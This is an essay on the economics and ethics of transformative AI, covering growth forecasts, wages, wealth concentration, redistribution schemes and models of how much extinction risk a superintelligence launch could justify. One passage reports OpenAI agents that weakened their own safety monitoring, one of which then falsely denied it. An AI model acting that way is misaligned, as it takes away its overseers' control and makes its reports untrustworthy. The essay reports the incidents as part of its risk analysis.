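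GATE's default elasticity is 0.61, which helps to explain its results. Automating 30% of tasks at that elasticity multiplies output by about 2.5, so an economy that did this over five years would grow by 20% a year during that time.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of US output, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by only 18%. But this calculation leaves everyone who used to do that work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by nearly 50% under the same assumptions. That is still a small gain from unlimited free cognitive work, and it would happen only once.

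There isn't much evidence for choosing between 0.3 and 0.61. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US, but that measures how easily companies swap capital for labour, which Jones and Tonetti point out is different from how easily one task can replace another. The elasticity might also change as AI spreads, since companies would have a strong reason to redesign their work around whatever had become free.

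Weak links also make the gains arrive late. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, going from 50% of work automated to 51% raises output by 2%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 11%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that steady automation would end in explosive growth, while Jones uses it to argue that the large gains are a long way off, because nearly all the weak links must be automated first. They therefore disagree about how soon AI and robots will automate the last few tasks.

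Binder thinks the last tasks to be automated will do little to limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the rest. The 20-fold figure is the fixed-proportions result, and it assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can retrain for the remaining tasks. Automating the rest by then is plausible for fiddly wiring jobs, but less so for work that customers or the law reserve for people.

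### How slowly growth might accelerate

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, that decline alone would raise output by about 1.7% a year, roughly in line with actual growth. For output to grow 30% a year, the remaining share would have to shrink by 23% a year, or by about 10% a year at GATE's elasticity of substitution.

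The historical figures are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic measurement". Their paper is also a draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

They use this history to simulate the future, letting automation speed up research and letting displaced workers move to other tasks. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must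 break down before then.)

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the fast version too slow, expecting earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by 2040. Neither version includes an AI that learns most remaining jobs within a few years, which many AI developers expect. Jones and Tonetti argue well that partial automation produces disappointing growth, but their evidence about how long automation will stay partial comes from machines that couldn't learn from written instructions.

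### Growth in 2025 and 2026

US growth so far looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.1% in 2025, while total output grew 2.5%. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau.

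Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous twelve years and 2.2% since 1947. AI may account for some of the recent improvement, but these figures don't isolate its effect. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so an industrial explosion has not begun.

These numbers fit the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two forecasts. They make GATE's default forecast for 2027 look very unlikely to be right, but they don't refute GATE's central claim about what happens once AI can do a large part of all work. Binder makes the same point about his own estimates. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are really making a prediction about technology, that full automation won't happen.

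A better test would compare economic growth with how much work AI can do. If AI could do 40% of economically useful tasks and world growth stayed near 3% for several years, GATE would be wrong even with all its more pessimistic assumptions. If growth passed 5% well before machines could do nearly everything, the slow forecast would be wrong.

Spending would give an earlier clue about weak links. If tasks are poor substitutes (σ below 1), then as AI makes some kinds of work cheaper, spending on that work falls as a share of the economy, even though people can buy more of it. If that share kept rising while prices fell, and the cheaper work was replacing other kinds, the case for weak links would look much weaker.

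The economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If a singularity were near, he reasoned, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should be making up more of that capital. Some of these trends appeared in US data, but they were slow, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

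One of his signs has become stronger since. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of US business output outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything, but eventually falls towards zero if some tasks always need people, because automated goods become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on human work. The record low is only weak evidence for full automation, because by their figures capital's share of income in private business had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, before AI could do many people's jobs.

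Binder's industrial explosion would be the easiest to recognise. Investors would bid for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Consumption would fall as a share of output, electricity generation would double in about four years, and the number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extrapolates recent production growth to about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031, but describes the figure as speculative because the current pace is probably unusual.

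## What would stay scarce, and who would receive the rest

Robots that build robots could make most manufactured things very cheap, but they couldn't add land to the centre of Paris. Positional goods, which people value because others have less of them, would also stay scarce. If every house on a street doubled in size, the same person would still own the biggest one.

Attention from particular people is also limited. An AI could teach a child patiently all day, but it couldn't give her more evenings with her father. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury as machine work gets cheap. That seems more likely for concerts than for medicine, since few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child just because it came from a machine.

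Political power may be the hardest of all to multiply, because one person's extra influence over a law comes at other people's expense.

### How spending moves to scarce things

Suppose a town has 100 households and 100 plots of land, all owned by landlords who live elsewhere. Each household earns $50,000 a year and spends $40,000 on things that machines can make and $10,000 on renting its plot. Automation then cuts the price of machine-made things by 90%, while incomes stay the same. Each household buys three times as many of them for $12,000, which leaves $38,000. There are still only 100 plots, so the households bid against each other until the rent on a plot reaches $38,000 a year. Rent has then risen from 20% to 76% of each household's spending, though each still has only one plot.

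If the households had wanted eleven times as many goods, they would have spent $44,000 on them and rents would have fallen to $6,000. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) gives the general rule that automation raises the rent on scarce things exactly when it lowers total spending on automated ones. Who gains from higher rents depends on who owns the scarce things. Households that owned their plots would pay the higher rent to themselves.

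The town example exaggerates how important land is today. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources, not counting urban land, receive about 5% of world income, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time. But the example does give a reason to doubt Musk's guess that money will stop being relevant, since people would still need some way to decide who gets the plots by the sea.

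### Energy, heat and space

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 1% of that sunlight, or 1,200 TW, in about 16 years. At 3% a year, that would take about 139 years.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If 1,200 TW came from nuclear fusion, it would add about 2.4 watts of heat for every square metre of the planet, somewhat less than the warming effect of all human activity since 1750. Solar panels would avoid most of this extra heat because they use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but at an average of 40 watts per square metre, panels supplying 1,200 TW would cover an area the size of Africa.

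These limits would end explosive growth within decades unless output came to need far less energy, but they wouldn't prevent a comfortable life for everyone. 1,200 TW shared among eight billion people is 150 kW each, about 15 times what the average American uses now.

Moving industry into space, as people usually suggest, would let growth continue for longer but not indefinitely. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, and factories far from the Earth wouldn't heat it. But at 30% growth a year, energy use would exceed the Sun's whole output after about 117 years. Growth would then have to slow, because even spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light couldn't reach new stars fast enough to sustain that rate. Space also has plenty of land, but land on Mars would be a poor substitute for people who want to live near their friends.

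### Wages when machines can do the work

High output doesn't guarantee high wages. Until now, investment in machines has tended to raise pay because employers have had to compete for people to run them. Trammell and Patel expect such investment to stop raising pay once robots can run the machines.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four futures. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can.

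| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

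In the model, automation lowers wages by making workers compete for the tasks that are left, while investment in new machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, some people end up doing jobs that a machine could do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. With the paper's parameters, wages then settle at little more than a third of their starting level, while output in the baseline AGI scenario grows by 18% a year.

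Korinek and Suh also try some variations. If AI speeds up research as well as production, wages benefit too. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages keep growing.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less gloomy about pay but no more hopeful about workers' share of income. He argues that once AI can do all essential work, nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If a computer could do an accountant's job for $8,000 a year, an accountant would earn at most about that much. Total computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

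Yet Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they used to, so employers in the wider economy would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn there. This argument assumes that workers don't need anything scarce apart from their own skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start out well paid because they have plenty of equipment. An AI-free zone would have to rent that equipment in competition with AI companies, which would pay far more for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources. Even where the argument holds, it applies only to total wages, so some workers could still earn less than before.

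### Who would own the machines

If wages shrink as a share of income, what people own matters more. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For company shares it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't become more productive when AI improves.

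Trammell and Patel think that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and get better returns. If two equal fortunes grew by 20% and 15% a year, the first would be about eight times as large as the second after 50 years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is bringing in modern equipment for workers who have too little of it.

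The essay's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate unless taxes or disasters break it up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages, but will probably be right about an automated future.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%, because investment would have to stay profitable forever, however many machines there were. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If they lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. If a fully automated economy doubled about once a year, as Binder estimates it could, machines would easily earn that much, but only until land or energy ran short. Albrecht may well be right about the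 distant future, but he allows that capital's share could level off at 70% or 80%, which would already leave most of the poorer half of Americans with very little of the income.

Musk's wealth illustrates the concern about ownership. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 took his net worth past $1.1 trillion. Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much" when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire.

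### Ways of sharing the income

| Remedy | How it works | What it needs politically |
|---|---|---|
| Universal high income | The federal government sends everyone large cheques | A much richer economy and a Congress willing to share it |
| Basic income | The state makes smaller regular payments out of taxes | A lasting majority for the taxes |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns assets and pays people dividends | Power to acquire the assets and restraint in spending them |
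| Shares donated by AI firms | A company's fund gives money away | Approval from directors and shareholders |
| Capital taxes | The state takes part of wealth or its returns | Cooperation between countries |

In April 2026, Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). He said it wouldn't cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply. Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls this possible but naive. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, thinks the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

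Musk could be right about average prices, but a cheque for everyone would push up the rent on scarce land. Timing is a bigger problem, because many people might lose their jobs long before the economy had grown enough to fund large payments easily. Paying each American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of current US output, and $5,000 a month would cost about half of it. An economy ten times larger could easily afford the higher amount.

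A smaller basic income could start sooner. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Amodei has suggested funding one through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. In Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood has called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*. American experience suggests that even small schemes meet resistance. In *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, the columnist Erika D. Smith (2026) writes that a Californian city gave more than 100 low-income residents cash for two years. Cities in 35 states followed, and then Republicans tried to ban the programmes.

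Altman no longer thinks that fixed cash payments would be enough on their own. Knight reports that in May 2026 he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", either of which would give people a stake in AI's output. Unlike a fixed payment, a stake grows with the economy. If a fund owned a fifth of all capital, and capital received 90% of the country's income, the fund would earn 18% of that income.

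Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare such proposals and conclude that a remedy will last only if it reaches the returns on computers and robots, since these returns will eventually make up nearly all income. Public ownership meets this condition, as does a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, but a basic income funded by wage taxes does not. In their model, countries with no large AI companies face a further difficulty because they cannot redistribute income that goes to foreign owners, just as they could not if the machines kept it.

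Politicians can also cut the payments from a public fund. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have often paid less than the original formula would give.

A company can also give shares away without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by another 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations or pay people directly. According to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026), the pledge came shortly before a stock market listing and amid growing public hostility to AI. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the public will have no vote on how to spend the money.

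Trammell and Patel prefer a steep, progressive tax on capital worldwide. They accept that it would slow growth by discouraging saving, and that owners would move their investments to countries with lower taxes. Moving investments would get easier as returns rose. An investor who starts with equal holdings in two countries and puts all new money into one needs about a decade to hold twice as much there at a 5% return, but less than a year at 100%. Owners might even put factories in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them.

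Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt the people they are supposed to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to a tax by saving less until returns rise enough to cover it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. This objection is serious while machines still make workers more productive, but much weaker under full automation. A wage that equals the cost of a replacement machine doesn't fall when there are fewer machines, though the tax would slow growth.

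Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Land can't move abroad, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than their owners earn from them, which is about 5% of income on Trammell and Patel's figures.

All of these remedies except the donated shares depend on ordinary people keeping some political power after employers stop needing them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could be easier then, since the state wouldn't have to reward hard work. They also admit that a government with a robot army could ignore its citizens. They mainly hope people could still cause enough destruction to demand a say. A commenter on the essay replied that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such threats would give the state a reason to want fewer people. The commenter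 has the better argument, which is a reason to set up funds and taxes while workers can still go on strike.

### Who would get a treatment for ageing

At the White House in September 2026, Musk predicted that everyone would get better healthcare than he gets now (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Life extension isn't a positional good, since one person's extra years don't shorten anyone else's. Whether most people could afford it would depend, as with brain implants, on the technology and who controlled it. A pill like rapamycin is cheap to copy once its patent expires. Gene therapies are much harder to make, and some cost more than $2 million per patient. AI might make production cheaper, but a company with a patent could still charge whatever rich patients would pay.

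HIV drugs are both an encouraging and a grim precedent. Effective combinations became available in 1996 and cost over $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered one for $350 a year, but by then millions of people had died without treatment. If poorer patients had to wait ten years for a treatment for ageing, the Gompertz law, with the risk of death doubling every eight years, implies that more than a fifth of 70-year-olds and about 45% of 80-year-olds would die in the meantime.

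Today a government would have good financial reasons to pay for such a treatment, because healthy people need less care and can work longer. Full automation would weaken those reasons, because people whose work nobody needed would pay little tax, and a state that had promised them a basic income might have to pay it for a thousand years.

Longer lives would also make wealth harder to redistribute. Trammell and Patel especially favour taxing large inheritances, because people tend to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they can spend themselves. But the state can collect this tax only when the owner dies. If a treatment cut a 70-year-old owner's yearly risk of death from 1 in 62 to 1 in 1,000, the number of such estates taxed each year would fall to about a sixteenth. Governments would then have to tax the living much more heavily to raise the same amount.

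## How much risk of catastrophe the gains could justify

Superintelligence will bring long lives and cheap goods only if it does what people want. An AI that understood human cells well enough to stop them ageing could also design a lethal virus. If it had aims of its own, or if a small group used it to seize power, people might never be able to correct the mistake. The failure could also kill everyone, rather than harming only some volunteers as a failed drug does in a trial.

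*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* lists the three routes to catastrophe covered in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the first in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason would not apply to an AI capable of ending ageing.

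By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. We can't infer from these incidents how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it hard to argue that developers already have their systems under control.

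### The bare calculation

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it goes well, she stops ageing and lives another 1,000 years on average. If it goes badly, she dies at once. With a chance *x* of catastrophe, launching it gives her an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 96%. **If she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept up to a 96% chance of death.**

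Very few people would take that gamble. The figure assumes that superintelligence would certainly end ageing in time for her, that nothing else would, that her thousandth year matters as much as her next one, and that nothing worse than death could happen. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives:

| Change | Highest risk she would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| In a tenth of catastrophes she suffers for 1,000 years, each as bad as a normal year is good | 87% |
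| The value of a life rises with the square root of its remaining length | 80% |
| A safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of ending ageing in time for her | 71% |
| Ordinary medicine has a 50% chance of ending ageing in time anyway | 48% |
| Each year of life counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years to her life | 33% |
| Years beyond a normal lifespan are worth nothing | 0% |

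(The row with discounting assumes a constant yearly risk of death, 1 in 40 without superintelligence and 1 in 1,000 with it.)

Changing two assumptions together can make a much bigger difference. If she discounts future years by 3% and thinks a safe superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending ageing in time, she should accept a risk of only about 7%. Both assumptions are plausible, given how long treatments for ageing could take to develop and test.

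The calculation also assumes that the choice is now or never, and that nobody else's life matters.

### How much risk wealth is worth

Charles Jones, who expects weak links to delay the largest gains from AI, has also studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society decides when to stop. Another year is worth the risk as long as

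chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption

The average American values a year of life at around $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about six. At first, the risk from a year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra goods, and eventually the risk is no longer worth taking.

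How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in either case, because 2% times six is more than 10%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, so these results mostly show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

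His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and lets AI reduce deaths as well. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest extinction risk worth taking is:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
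| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2. If a year of life at today's consumption is worth six units of satisfaction, a year with unlimited consumption is worth only seven. Ordinary growth would also eventually provide much of that extra unit, which lowers the acceptable risk from one in seven to one in fourteen.

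The value of extra years of life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the second hundred years are as good as the first. So unless people's appetite for consumption is nearly unlimited, abundance alone justifies only a small risk of extinction. Justifying a larger risk requires the prospect of longer life, which depends on treatments that are still experimental.

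### Bostrom on when to launch

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for another paper.

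His simplest model is the bare calculation with 1,400 years instead of 1,000, which raises the limit to 97%. He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. The best time to launch is when the lives lost by waiting any longer would outweigh the gain in safety:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
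|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

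The "launch now" entries in the first column follow from the assumptions, even though they look reckless. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, however high it was to begin with.

That 19% depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom chose 1 in 40 because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it puts far too many deaths in the near future, since most people alive are young. He says himself that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population, less than a third of the rate in his model. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula says to launch at a risk of about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is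 then about 11 years instead of eight months. (The true figure is a little lower, because today's population would get older during the wait.)

Bostrom's later models add discounting, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and aversion to risk. They also assume that safety research would speed up once a dangerous system existed, because researchers could study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the following five years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and pausing just before full deployment.

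Pausing late is sensible, but the burst of progress is a guess. OpenAI can already study the agents that weakened its monitoring, but it still can't fully explain why they did it. If the burst didn't come, rushing to build the system would have used up time for safety research and gained little.

Critics raised other problems in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that the paper omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Another complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, although he accepts that a breakthrough would justify waiting much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving brains for later revival, would be a good reason to slow down.

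He also said that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, and was working out what follows from it because it might be part of a more plausible view. That is legitimate philosophy, but the paper's opening comparison with surgery doesn't include this qualification, and many readers will remember the comparison better than the caveats.

### What a year's delay costs

If superintelligence would end ageing for everyone, delaying it by a year would deprive about 0.75% of people alive today of their chance at a very long life. **Counting only their lives, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.** That is easy if the risk is 20%, since safety research would only have to reduce it to just over 19%. If the risk is only 1%, a year of research would have to eliminate three-quarters of it.

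If the benefits are uncertain, a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify delay. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of ending ageing in time, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.55 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a 1% chance, it would need to reduce the risk by about 0.15 points. The required reduction doesn't shrink in proportion to the chance of success, because a catastrophe would also take away the ordinary years that people have left.

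Competition between companies makes waiting harder to justify. Suppose a careful company could launch a superintelligence today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival could launch one in a year with a 20% risk. If the careful company waits and its rival launches first, the delay has doubled the risk. But every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and when they all act on that belief, nobody has time to do the research that would reduce the risk.

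Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, secret or military projects could take over the work, computing power could build up and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary pause could become permanent. He thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, though he puts current leads at a few months. He also suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A commenter objected that much of his list describes pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a pause well. That is fair, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to consider the chance that it will fail.

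Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and safety research. He later found that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which the best choice was to pause.

Safety also costs little compared with what it protects. By Jones's figures, the life of a typical 40-year-old American is worth about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption.

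### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. They would lose very little from a delay of a few decades, so counting their interests strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to launch a superintelligence from humanity's point of view. Waiting reduces the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might prevent. Suppose these other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if people launch when the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if the risk starts at 20%. Binder was still surprised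 by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, and that better safety techniques might therefore encourage some of them to launch sooner.

A LessWrong commenter replied that most people don't care that much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But people can value their grandchildren's lives less than their own and still care whether any grandchildren exist.

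Even a small concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launching superintelligence. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. With a risk of catastrophe that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Each person would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. So people could favor waiting even if they cared less about people in the year 3000 than about their own children.

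In Bostrom's basic model, a 3% discount rate lengthens that eight-month wait to 2.6 years, because people who care less about distant centuries have less reason to rush towards them. But if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

In Jones's model, reducing the discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't affect deaths, since there is more future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. The 91% partly reflects a population that keeps growing because births stay constant while deaths fall. In a simpler example with a stable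 number of births, Jones gets 50%. Both figures assume the choice is now or never. If people could have the same long lives after a safer launch 20 years later, future generations would have no reason to want the gamble.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction have a reason to discount the future, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

### Consent

A company that launched a superintelligence would gamble with everyone's life, whereas a patient who chooses risky surgery gambles only with her own. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He also doubts that people's real preferences resemble those in Bostrom's model, and expects that most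 people would find it absurd to risk extinction for a thousand-year life.

A LessWrong commenter argued that the bare calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of the second plan, yet the first is worse in one respect, because it probably leaves no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that the calculation is meant to show only that, under the model's assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that picking people to kill might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same limitation, since it treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people.

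The best reply to Häggström is that delay is imposed on people too. Someone dying of cancer hasn't agreed to wait ten years for a safer launch. But if she dies during a pause, she dies of a disease that nobody gave her, whereas a launch that went wrong would kill people who had refused the risk and might have lived for decades. The healthy still have no right to ignore the dying, but because of this difference, it is up to those who want to launch to get the public's agreement. That could be hard because, as Bostrom notes, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and the healthy.

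## Whether endless life and plenty would be good to have

The bare calculation, under which a woman could accept a 96% risk of death, gave her thousandth year of life the same value as her next one. Bernard Williams thought a life that long would be unbearable. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count, she has been 42 for 300 years. She has become cold, bored and joyless. She refuses another dose and dies.

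### Boredom, or becoming someone else

Williams thought that people need what he called categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as wanting dinner or a painkiller, depend on the assumption that the person will still be alive.

Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would face a dilemma. If Elina keeps the same character, only so many things can interest her, and eventually she will have done them all. If her character changes enough to give her new interests, the person who enjoys them may no longer be Elina, or may care about things that mean nothing to her now. He thought both outcomes were bad and concluded, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) puts it, that "no immortal life is desirable for beings like us".

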